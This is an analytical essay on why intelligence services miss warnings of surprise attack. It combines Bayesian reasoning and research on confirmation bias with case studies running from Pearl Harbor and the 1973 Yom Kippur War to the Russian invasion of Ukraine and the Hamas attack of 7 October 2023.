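Doubts about a source can hide the same mistake. In 1962, Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick points out that an analyst who doubted them may have done so only because sending missiles seemed too foolish for the Soviet Union. To avoid this, an analyst would have to judge the refugees on things like their eyesight, motives and earlier reports.

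The odds form of Bayes' rule gives some protection, because the analyst judges how likely the sign would be if war were coming and how likely it would be if war were not, without having to say whether war will come. Zlotnick thought this would also free analysts from having to defend positions they had already taken. But he did not think the mathematics could prevent mistaken judgements about individual pieces of evidence. An analyst convinced of peace can always think of another reason why the sign would appear in peacetime, and will tend to find it persuasive.

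### Signs taken one at a time

An analyst can judge every sign correctly and still go wrong by returning to the prior after each report instead of updating the last estimate. With the prior of 1 in 50, the cancelled leave alone gives a probability of 3 percent, the bridges alone about 8 percent and the evacuation alone 34 percent. The analyst would never estimate more than 34 percent, although the three signs together give 75 percent.

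American analysts worked rather like this in 1973. Heuer quotes the intelligence agencies' own review from that December, which found that analysts had often hastily compared the day's material with the previous day's, then written it up in "assembly line fashion" without systematically considering the accumulated evidence. He observes that a single report seldom changes an established view, so a long series of reports, taken one at a time, can leave the view untouched even when together they should overturn it.

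### Premises that never change

In the worked example, strong signs of war are also strong signs that the assumption has failed, because war is 200 times as likely if the assumption fails as if it holds. If the analysts apply Bayes' rule to the assumption, their doubt about it rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent after the cancelled leave and the bridges, and to about 75 percent after the evacuation. An analyst who leaves the assumption out of the calculation will begin the next crisis with the same 10 percent doubt, or no doubt at all.

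Douglas MacEachin, who once ran the CIA's analysis, writes in the foreword to Heuer's book that analysts too often interpret new information through their existing model instead of using it to reassess that model's premises. He adds that, according to the research Heuer draws on, expertise does not protect analysts from this tendency, and the confidence that comes with expertise can make its effects worse.

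A psychological experiment that Heuer describes suggests how this happens. People looked at blurred pictures of everyday subjects, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, which slowly came into focus. Those who started with a blurrier picture, or looked at a blurred one for longer, needed a clearer picture before they could recognise the subject. Heuer thinks they formed an early guess and fitted the later details to it. If the result carries over to intelligence work, analysts who have followed an enemy since the evidence was vague will be slower to see a change than a newcomer who meets the same evidence late. The experiment cannot establish that, but it fits the common observation that newcomers sometimes notice what specialists have missed.

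### Can more evidence correct the error?

Even a large amount of evidence may not correct a biased analyst. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a mathematical model in which this can happen. People in the model receive a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true, and sometimes misread a signal against their current belief as one that supports it. They become overconfident, and the hypothesis they favour may even be more likely to be wrong than right. If they misread contrary signals often enough, they can become almost certain of a false hypothesis.

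Rabin and Schrag assume that people misread evidence at some rate. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) try to explain why in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. A person interprets each ambiguous signal according to their current belief, then remembers the interpretation and forgets that the signal was ambiguous. The prior therefore affects later beliefs twice, once directly and once through the remembered interpretations.

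They illustrate this with two people who see the same signals. Applied to warning, suppose that war is coming and that a clear signal points the right way two times out of three, so each one doubles or halves the odds of war. One person starts with a 75 percent belief in war and the other with 25 percent. In the first twelve periods they see three clear signs of war, two clear signs of peace and five ambiguous ones, and nothing happens in the other two. If they ignored the ambiguous signs, which contain no information in this model, they would end at 86 and 40 percent. Instead, each reads all five as confirming what they expected, and they end at 99.5 and 2 percent. The second person is now almost certain of peace, even though the clear signs should have made them more worried about war.

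With clear signals of this quality, people who always interpret ambiguous signs to fit their beliefs can stay wrong forever if more than a quarter of the signs are ambiguous. The share of ambiguous signs is probably much higher in a crisis.

According to Fryer and colleagues, someone who must act at once, with no time to learn more, does nearly as well as possible by interpreting an ambiguous sign according to current belief. The damage comes from recording that interpretation as a fact. A duty officer may have good reason to call a troop movement an exercise in the morning report. But if the file says only "exercise" and not "exercise or preparation for attack", next week's analyst will count it as one more harmless exercise.

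In a test of the model, 608 people online read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty and rated which side each summary supported. People at opposite extremes of belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations in their ratings of the same summaries. More than half the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics, but even random changes of mind would produce that result in many people, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The effect on interpretation is more convincing, though the participants were members of the public reading about political questions, not analysts reading about troops.

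### When opposite readings are both reasonable

A well-known 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show that people reason badly in this way. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies, and both groups became surer of what they already believed. Lord and his colleagues objected to people using "evidence already processed in a biased manner" to strengthen the belief that had produced the bias. They did not object to the earlier step, in which people trusted a study more when it agreed with their expectations.

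Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one of their examples, Smith and Jones have left an unfinished chess game on a table, and Alice and Bob both see that white is winning. Alice thinks that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks that Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about what good chess looks like, and each reasons correctly from a different belief about who is playing white.

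Analysts can disagree in the same way about an enemy whose propaganda suddenly becomes friendlier. One who thinks the enemy uses propaganda to deceive will suspect an attempt to lull the victim, as Ramsey and Boerner did. One who thinks it reflects policy will see a reduced risk of war. Jern and colleagues prove that the same evidence can rationally move two people in opposite directions only when some background belief, apart from the hypothesis itself, affects what the evidence means. If two analysts agree on how likely a sign is before an attack and how likely it is otherwise, it must move them in the same direction, however far apart they started. When they disagree about what a sign means, they can therefore identify the background belief and look for evidence about it. In the propaganda case, they could check what the enemy's broadcasts were like before its earlier attacks.

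They also ran an experiment in which 417 people judged an imaginary patient's illness after two contradictory test results. In one version, the background facts made it rational to become more certain of the first diagnosis. When they also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent of the people in that version became more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control group. When they left out this question, the most common response was to become less certain. So people respond to background facts roughly as the theory requires, but many get it wrong.

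This reply weakens the case against someone who merely reads a sign differently from a colleague, but it doesn't excuse an analyst who throws the discounted sign away. Jern and colleagues keep a small probability in their model that the unlikely test result is correct, and they accept that people who drop it become overconfident. In the polar bear example, a second report from an independent witness raises the probability from one in 10,000 to about 9 percent. A listener who had dismissed the first report completely would still be at one in 10,000.

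Jern and colleagues also describe a pattern that no background belief can justify, such as a gambler becoming surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. Under Bayes' rule, the absence of troops at a border can lower the odds of war only if their arrival would raise them. An intelligence chief who would have taken an empty canal bank as evidence of peace must therefore take one crowded with troops as evidence of war, and can dispute only how strong that evidence is.

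## Did other surprise attacks follow the same pattern?

American analysts also watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies in the autumn of 1973 and thought an attack unlikely. The United States had indicator lists and a permanent Watch Committee to read them. Yet the committee reported on 4 October that major Arab-Israeli hostilities remained unlikely in the immediate future. On 6 October, after news of the fighting had reached the CIA, the committee still found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive. It thought the Egyptians or Syrians might have been preparing a raid, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013).

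### The United States in October 1973

A post-mortem that the intelligence agencies' joint staff finished in December 1973 called the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes some of that evidence, including a CIA report of 29 September that set out a Syrian plan to retake the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, on a front 80 kilometres wide. Three infantry divisions had already deployed, and brigade commanders had their orders. The report went to very few readers and did not change the agency's view. The next day the CIA told Kissinger that the military moves looked "very ominous", but that Sadat's policy since the spring amounted to an admission that the Arabs were not ready for war.

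The Americans assumed that Arab leaders knew they would lose a war and so would not start one. This assumption resembled the Concept but was in one respect harder to refute. AMAN had named the weapons that would make it reconsider if Egypt acquired them. Many American analysts thought the Arabs had given up hope of a classic military victory for a generation, so no weapons Egypt was likely to buy would have changed their view.

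In a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint forecast, US intelligence agencies judged in May 1973 that war was unlikely in the next few weeks, but added that if Egypt did attack, it would do so despite the military consequences. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further in a memo of 31 May. Its analyst Roger Merrick argued that Sadat would fight to make the great powers intervene, and called war by autumn a "better than even bet" if the coming debate at the United Nations failed to move the two sides. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, later obtained and published the memo, and its *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009) quotes the condition about the UN debate.

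The post-mortem called this memo "a case of wisdom lost", and the bureau itself seems to have lost some confidence in its forecast. On paper, it rated war as more likely than not in May, but when Kissinger asked it for a quick assessment on 30 September, with the Syrian tanks in place, it called the chance of an attack "dubious". Merrick later recalled that the bureau had gone on defending its earlier forecast until the war began, so its members may have disagreed.

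The NSA had the firmest view. According to the NSA's *The Yom Kippur War of 1973*, an in-house history, a chief of staff there became convinced early that war was coming, and more and more analysts agreed during September. The intern had joined the Middle East office only a few weeks before, and the agency sent her to brief other services because she was persuasive. On 4 October she faced a sceptical audience. General Daniel Graham, a senior intelligence official, was worried enough to have her repeat the briefing for Samuel Hoskinson, the agencies' Middle East expert. Hoskinson replied that the political climate was wrong for an attack and that all the evidence could come from heavier exercise activity. The Watch Committee's report came out that afternoon. (Two weeks later the director of central intelligence asked Graham to run the post-mortem.)

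An exercise could explain the evidence, as Hoskinson said, but so could an attack. The NSA's account records no reason he gave for thinking an exercise was the better explanation. He seems to have chosen it because of the political climate.

An early memo for the inquiry, released in the CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973), explains why analysts found it plausible that Egypt was only holding an exercise. Egyptian troops had stood ready along the canal for years, and Sadat had declared 1971 the year of decision and then let it pass. The activity of late September looked to analysts like "carbon copies" of earlier exercises. The army lieutenant colonel who wrote the memo wanted the inquiry to find out how this exercise had differed from the earlier ones and why analysts had discounted the differences. He also thought the signs on the Syrian front were clearer and more numerous, which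 suggests that the Egyptian precedents had reassured people about both fronts.

American analysts also deferred to Israel. Penney explains that they expected Israeli intelligence to know of any major attack on Israel, and Israel to ask for help. The agreement between the two services must have looked like confirmation, but the American view partly depended on the Israeli one. On 5 October the American defence attaché in Tel Aviv reported that the Israelis were wavering and had asked for guidance, but Washington sent none.

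Keeley, who has worked as a historian for both the NSA and the CIA, argues in *NSA Was Right* (2023) that the warning was available but the CIA's analysts could not accept it. The NSA's specialists had noticed changes in how the Egyptians protected their communications and considered them a sign of war. The CIA's analysts were not experts in signals and took whatever the NSA sent as more evidence of an exercise. They also received about 200 NSA reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most of them could digest. But a British colonel on the Joint Intelligence Committee staff, working from similar traffic, became convinced in early October that an attack was imminent.

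Most of the NSA's reports are still secret, as Keeley admits, so nobody outside the agencies can check how clear they were. Because the NSA turned out to be right, it also has good reason to remember being more certain than it was. Information sharing failed too, because Kissinger did not tell the CIA he had heard from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that war was coming. But understanding the Syrian plan of 29 September took no expertise in signals intelligence. The main fault in Washington was the assumption, and an NSA historian quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library blamed "self-delusion".

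### Pearl Harbor

The modern study of surprise attack began with Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She borrowed two terms from radio engineering. A signal is evidence that points to what the enemy will really do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals in 1941 but could not pick them out of the noise.

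In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers read the message. It now looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. On 27 November Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. This was a good forecast, since Japan attacked the Philippines and landed on the Kra Peninsula within hours of the raid on Hawaii.

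Before Pearl Harbor, American leaders expected war with Japan and did not explain away the signs of it. They were wrong about where Japan would attack first, but they had little evidence about the location. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later objected that Wohlstetter had overstated the signals, because no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence, and Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the plan.

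The failure at Pearl Harbor therefore came more from thin evidence than from misinterpretation, though an assumption helped make the evidence thin. The army commander in Hawaii expected sabotage by local residents and parked his aircraft close together so that fewer guards could watch them. Commanders also made too little use of their reconnaissance aircraft, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much evidence was missing because their beliefs kept them from looking for it.

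### China's entry into the Korean War

Nine years later the Americans had much better evidence of a possible attack. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur drove the North Korean army back towards the Chinese border. Ovodenko (2007) describes numerous intelligence reports and repeated verbal warnings that China might intervene. The best-known warning came early on 3 October, when Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would act if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Many officials in Washington thought he was bluffing.

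On 12 October 1950 the CIA judged that China could intervene in Korea but probably would not that year unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war. Few people thought Moscow wanted a world war that autumn, so the Chinese armies gathering across the border in Manchuria looked less dangerous than they were. AMAN had better reason when it later assumed, in much the same way, that Syria would go to war only if Egypt did.

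The assumption persisted even after the Chinese attacked. In late October they routed an American force at Unsan in North Korea, then pulled back. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* says they withdrew to lure the Americans further from their supplies. Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, dismissed the battle as unimportant and kept insisting that China would not intervene in force. On 24 November MacArthur told the American ambassador that only 25,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. There were probably around 300,000, and their main offensive began within days.

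Grabo warns that a lull with few new signs often comes just before an attack. The fighting at Unsan was surely much less likely if China meant to stay out of the war than if it meant to come in, so Willoughby should have judged the risk greater after the battle than before it, even once the Chinese had withdrawn.

The evidence was incomplete, and the Americans miscounted the Chinese troops partly because they marched at night and hid by day. But the Americans had prisoners, a lost battle and an explicit threat, so most of the fault lay with the assumption and with MacArthur's plans. He had denounced a proposal to keep his troops back from the border as appeasement, and he would have had to stop his offensive if he accepted the warning.

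How much blame the analysts deserve is less certain. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) counts both the North Korean attack in June and the Chinese entry as intelligence failures. *A Personal Perspective* (Patton, 2002) replied that this was unbalanced and unjust to the analysts, including those who had reached the wrong conclusions. Grabo writes that the June attack largely surprised the intelligence agencies and surprised policymakers even more. She thinks the worried reports of that spring never reached policymakers, in which case disbelief does not explain their surprise.

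### RYAN

An assumption can also make harmless events look like warning signs. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then set up a worldwide programme to detect the preparations, called RYAN from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London station a list of things to watch. Officers were to note lit windows and parked cars at government buildings after hours, unusual movements by senior officials, blood-donor drives, and any rise in the price paid to donors, although British donors were unpaid. They were also to watch church leaders and bankers, because Moscow thought the government might tell them about an attack in advance.

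Lights burning late in a ministry were not an absurd indicator to watch for. American lists from the 1950s had asked embassy staff in Moscow to look for closed underground stations and missing fire engines. But ministries work late for many reasons, such as a budget or a crisis elsewhere, so lit windows are about as likely whether or not an attack is planned (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Someone who already believes an attack is planned can still read every lit window as confirmation.

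The programme also gave officers a reason to send reports that supported the belief. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that he and his colleagues did not think an attack was coming but reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Analysts in Moscow then received reports from many capitals that looked independent but had all been prompted by the same instruction.

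In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, advised against raising the alert of Western forces in response. That was fortunate, because a Western alert during a nuclear exercise was the kind of warning sign that RYAN, the Soviet intelligence programme, was set up to detect.

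Historians disagree about how great the danger was. In 1984 American estimates held that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack and that their talk of war was largely propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the evidence in 1990, thought the agencies had been too quick to dismiss Soviet fears and that the risk had been serious. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare was much exaggerated. If the board was right, each side had interpreted the other's behaviour to fit its own assumption, with Andropov's officers mistaking routine activity for preparations for an attack and American analysts dismissing real fear as propaganda.

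The Soviet assumption was clearly at fault, because there was no planned attack. RYAN therefore shows the risk of the obvious remedy for 1973, telling analysts to assume the worst. In a nuclear crisis, a false alarm could have been worse than anything Israel suffered from failing to foresee a real attack.

### The warning before Russia invaded Ukraine

American intelligence was right in 2022 on the main question, whether Russia would invade Ukraine. From the autumn of 2021 American officials told allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion, and in early December they released an estimate that Russia might assemble 175,000 troops. They also published some of what they knew about Russian plans to stage a pretext. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to attack. The invasion began six days later.

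Britain shared the American view, but several other governments did not, although they could all see the troops. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. In late January, Ukraine's President Zelensky had complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

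The doubters had some good reasons. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them. The new build-up was so visible that it looked like an attempt to apply pressure, and Grabo notes that abundant evidence can make people sceptical, because they wonder why an enemy who wants surprise would be so obvious. The Americans could not show everyone the sources behind their claims, and allies remembered that in 2003 the United States had gone to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. It was reasonable for allies to give American claims less weight because of that record, as long as they still gave them some.

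The French were also right about how much Russia would lose by invading. They wrongly inferred that Putin would not invade, which assumed that he saw those losses as they did. American analysts had made the same inference about Sadat. In 2022 the Americans expected Kyiv to fall within days, so they didn't have to explain why Russia would start a war that would go badly. Their unusually good intelligence about Russian plans probably mattered most, but overestimating the Russian army may have made the correct forecast easier to believe.

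### What a collection of failures can prove

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, a problem Jervis admitted in his own field. A researcher who chooses surprises and then looks for discounted signs will nearly always find some. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) lists psychology as one of the two explanations that receive the most attention, especially the tendency to discount information that conflicts with prevailing beliefs. But analysts also discount such information in the many crises that end quietly.

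Suppose analysts discount 100 alarming military build-ups and an attack follows five of them. Historians write books about those five, and in each case an assumption overrode the warning signs. But the analysts were right the other 95 times. To find out whether they discounted too much, a researcher would also need the cases in which analysts discounted a build-up and no attack came, and the cases in which an intelligence service raised the alarm, whether or not an attack followed. Nobody has a complete record of these, partly because a warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm.

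Hindsight distorts even the cases that historians do have. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He also told some of them how it had ended, but gave different groups different endings. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more probable, and they could not fully ignore it when he asked them to.

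The American inquiry of 1973 faced the same problem. The lieutenant colonel's memo includes a table of what the agencies had known before the war, but he admitted that he had selected only the more positive indications. The signs that had reassured analysts were "not so easily listed" and would need more research, so a reader of the table sees the warnings without them.

In *How Was Israel Caught Off-Guard?*, written after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Levite (2024) argues that many studies of surprise assume the victim had good enough warning, but have no benchmark for how much warning is normally available. Levite adds that these studies tend to merge the failure to foresee an attack with the failure to be ready for one.

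These objections limit what the cases can prove about how often assumptions do harm. They are weaker against a claim about how assumptions do harm, if documents written before the attack, and so without hindsight, record the reasoning. The CIA's assessment of 30 September 1973 recorded both the ominous troop movements and the belief that outweighed them.

### Are such failures inevitable?

Betts thinks that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He argues that an enemy hides his preparations and may not have decided whether to attack, so the signs are usually ambiguous until very late. The leaders who read the analysis have strong beliefs and little time. Reforms that correct one kind of error tend to cause another, so reducing missed attacks, for example, tends to increase false alarms. Betts accepts that intelligence services can improve a little, but he concludes that governments should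 design their policies to survive a failure of warning.

Levite's 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* challenged the pessimistic part of this argument by comparing Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers read enough Japanese naval traffic to work out the target and the approximate date, and the navy was waiting. Levite inferred that the problem at Pearl Harbor was poor evidence, and that good enough evidence can overcome psychological resistance to warnings. Betts replied that the comparison was unfair because the United States and Japan were already at war by June 1942, so nobody had to be persuaded that Japan would attack.

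Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) makes a broader comparison of failures and successes, including terrorist plots that the authorities stopped. He found that general strategic warnings seldom led to action. Warnings worked when they were precise, concerned a particular attack and reached leaders who were willing to listen. Marwan's last message prompted Meir's government to act, but it came too late.

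The 2022 invasion of Ukraine is evidence against part of Betts's objection to Levite. The Americans used specific intelligence to identify the coming invasion before the large-scale war had begun, despite a plausible belief that the consequences would deter Putin. The case also supports Betts, because other governments heard the warning repeatedly over several months and still did not believe it. Better evidence can evidently overturn an assumption, but only if the people who hold the assumption receive that evidence in a form they trust.

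When Betts calls failure "inevitable", he means that every service will sometimes fail, not that any particular failure was unavoidable or that all services must fail equally often. Willoughby, for example, could have taken Unsan seriously. Levite now sounds much like Betts on what governments should do about the failures that remain. He wants them to revise what they expect from warning and to stop treating predictions as a substitute for preparing for unforeseen attacks.

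## Why did Israel miss the signs again on 7 October 2023?

In September 2023 the Israeli press ran many articles about the failure of 1973 as its fiftieth anniversary approached. Two weeks before 7 October, the commander of Unit 8200, AMAN's signals intelligence unit, wrote to his unit that the error could recur and asked for more vigilance, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). At about 6.30 a.m. on 7 October, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, fired thousands of rockets into Israel and sent its fighters through the border barrier. They and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Few armies can have studied a surprise more closely than Israel's had studied 1973, so the attack is a hard test of the idea that studying one failure prevents the next.

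### What Israel believed about Hamas

Israel assumed that it had deterred Hamas, and that Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in war. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the first belief came largely from an 11-day operation in May 2021, after which Israel also thought it had countered Hamas's tunnels. Hamas then stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. The second belief supported a policy of letting in Qatari money and giving entry permits to Gazan merchants. The army's inquiry, quoted by Israel365 News, describes a belief that better living conditions would reduce Hamas's "motivation for war".

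This evidence was weaker than it looked, because Hamas would have kept quiet and taken the money whether it had given up on war or needed two years to prepare for one. The army now thinks Hamas came out of the 2021 fighting more confident.

Israel also assumed that any attack would be small. Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, had prepared for a surprise raid by several dozen men at six to eight points. Hamas had more than 60 routes, according to DW. This assumption probably did more harm than the first on the night before the attack, because several commanders did think something might happen.

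### The plan and the sergeant

| Date | What Israel saw | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 and May 2022 | Two versions of a Hamas plan to overrun the army's Gaza Division and attack nearby communities | A guide for building up forces; unrealistic |
| 2023 | Hamas's elite Nukhba units rehearse seizing outposts and kibbutzim and taking hostages | Showmanship |
| Months before the attack | About 30 trucks of armed men drive along the fence, up to three times a day | Routine |
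| 6 October | An unusually quiet border, after a summer of Friday riots | Calm |
| Evening of 5 October to early 7 October | About 45 Israeli SIM cards gradually come on in Gaza | An exercise, as before |
| Night of 6–7 October | Suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units | Hamas fears an Israeli attack |

The Israelis called Hamas's attack plan "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, the 2018 version was fairly conceptual, while the 2022 version had clear operational details. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 but sent no reinforcements, as no new intelligence came in. A Southern Command document of about 60 pages from November 2022 had one page on the possibility of a large above-ground attack. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023 and had earlier headed both AMAN and Southern Command, says he learned of the plan only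 after the war had begun.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, known as V., studied Hamas's training exercises and argued that its units were practising the steps of the "Jericho Wall" plan. In an email quoted in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), she wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel, called her scenario "imaginary".

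Although an exercise is weak evidence by itself, as AMAN had insisted in 1973, V. was comparing this one with a captured plan. Units are much more likely to rehearse a plan's steps if somebody means to use it than if it is only an aspiration, so the rehearsals should have counted against the view that Hamas was only building up its forces. V.'s warning never reached Southern Command. Unit 8200 also finished a detailed report on Hamas's raid training three weeks before the attack, but sent it only to the division, so it did not reach Southern Command either.

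A warning sign can gradually stop causing alarm. According to a source quoted in Ilnai's *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (2024), Hamas first sent one truck, then ten, and eventually 30 every morning, until everyone on the Israeli side was used to them.

In the last weeks before the attack, Southern Command set up "red teams", groups whose task is to challenge the accepted view, to test whether Hamas really wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation.

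### The phones that came on and the phones that stayed on

Hamas's fighters needed Israeli SIM cards to use their phones in Israel. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had set up an operation to detect when those cards were activated, the details of which remain classified.

Israeli intelligence had listed this in advance among the possible early signs of a limited raid. But the warning model that Southern Command, AMAN and the Shin Bet had built for a Nukhba raid had a different main indicator, the disappearance of the fighters' phones from the network. They expected raiders to approach the fence through tunnels, where phones have no signal. Around 3 a.m. on 7 October, Southern Command's intelligence officer consulted the model and asked Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet about the phones. Both told him that the Nukhba were still in range and going about their routine. He told his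 commander that the other side was more alert than usual, "but I don't understand why."

The model relied on a step that Hamas might take but did not have to. Hamas attacked above ground, so the phones never disappeared, and most of the fighters got their orders only at about 4 a.m. Their absence from the tunnels reassured Israel about a kind of raid Hamas was not planning. The coverage may also have been thinner than Southern Command supposed. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports the army's finding that Unit 8200 had deliberately not tracked lower-ranking Hamas members, which is hard to reconcile with the unit's firm answer about their phones.

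The other sign, the activation of SIM cards, seemed less alarming because it had happened twice before without an attack. The Shin Bet counted about 45 cards activated gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, Michigan Public (2025) reports. It had counted 38 during the holidays of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, according to Israel Hayom (2025), and officers had put those activations down to drills. Halevi maintains that the earlier activations were not on the same scale, The National (2025) reports, but by the Shin Bet's count the increase was only about a fifth.

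A warning sign can still be useful after two false alarms. Suppose the SIM cards had been activated only two other times in eighteen months, for a week each time. They would then have been on in about one ordinary week in 39. If Hamas was certain to activate them before a raid, the likelihood ratio would be about 39, enough to raise the estimated probability of a raid from 0.1 percent to nearly 4 percent. If they had been on in one ordinary week in four, the estimate would rise only to 0.4 percent. Commanders were told that night that it had happened "many times before", according to a timeline in The Jerusalem Post, but an exact count would have been more useful to them.

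The earlier alarms may not have been false, either. Israel learned only during the war that Hamas had come close to carrying out "Jericho Wall" around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, roughly when the SIM cards had been activated before. Israeli intelligence had recorded each activation as a drill, which made the next one look harmless. AMAN had a similar experience after December 1972, when Sadat apparently planned an attack and dropped it.

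### Why no general alert followed

At about 1 a.m., the Shin Bet's southern office circulated a summary listing several signs that Hamas was preparing an attack, alongside signs of "routine and restraint". The office judged that Hamas did not want escalation. At 3.03 a.m. the agency warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that the activity might point to "an offensive action", but did not say when it might happen or how large it might be.

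Halevi's office woke him at 3.20. According to *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026), he wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page, then listed what Hamas might be planning. His list included a landing at Zikim beach and an infiltration through a known tunnel in the south, but not a mass invasion.

At 3.30 Halevi spoke to Yaron Finkelman, who had headed Southern Command for less than 100 days, and to the head of the Operations Directorate. According to Israel National News, Finkelman mentioned the possibility of a surprise raid, but by Ilnai's account he also said everyone agreed that the chance of an attack in the coming hours was almost zero. Halevi approved an extra drone, asked for ground troops at the beach and the tunnel, and told Finkelman to be ready for the morning.

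He also wanted all this done quietly. If Hamas noticed unusual army activity, it might realise that Israel was monitoring the SIM cards. It might also strike first, believing that Israel was about to attack, a danger that the Shin Bet in particular stressed. A senior air force officer, told to avoid anything conspicuous, went back to sleep until the sirens sounded.

Even the modest orders were only partly carried out. No ground force went to the tunnel, and Finkelman sent no extra troops to the beach because a squad from another brigade was already there. The Gaza Division's commander expected a bomb on the fence or an anti-tank missile, so he told his brigades to stay away from the fence that morning. Months earlier he had put the whole sector on high alert for an attack that never came. This time the 671 soldiers at the division's posts got no alert, and 157 of them died that day.

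The Shin Bet's chief met his regional heads at 4.30 a.m. and sent a special team south, prepared for a local raid or a kidnapping. The prime minister's military secretary did not hear of the signs until just after 6 a.m., according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Just before October 7, thousands of Israeli sim cards activated in Gaza*.

Waking those soldiers would have caused very little disruption, unlike the mobilisation that Meir's government had to consider in 1973. Even a 1 percent chance of a raid would have justified waking them. The main drawback was the risk to the source, but the army's inquiry found that the troops could have been made readier without that risk.

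### What the inquiries found

The army published its main inquiries in February 2025, and the Shin Bet published its own summary the following week. Both organizations concluded that they had failed to treat "Jericho Wall" as a threat to prepare for, and that nobody had put the night's signs together. The army found that officers had explained each sign separately, mainly by pointing to similar past incidents. It thought a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert.

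The army and the Shin Bet disagree about the assumption. In its report, the Shin Bet says it "did not assess that Hamas was deterred" and describes the 2021 fighting as a success for Hamas. Yet its 1 a.m. summary reached the same conclusion that someone who believed in deterrence would have. The Shin Bet also links the attack partly to Israel's internal divisions in 2023, whereas the army believes Hamas had decided earlier. The Shin Bet argues that the army was responsible for warning of war, while it handled terrorism itself. Ynetnews' *'Impossible without Shin Bet'* reports that, during the army's inquiry, its generals insisted that any account of the final night must include the Shin Bet, which was responsible for monitoring Hamas's SIM cards.

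A panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In November 2025 it rejected the claim that Israel had lacked information. The intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to the panel's summary, quoted by JNS. The Shin Bet, however, had complained that intelligence was generally scarce. They can both be right, because Israel had excellent evidence about the plan and the training but very little about what Hamas was doing in the last hours before the attack.

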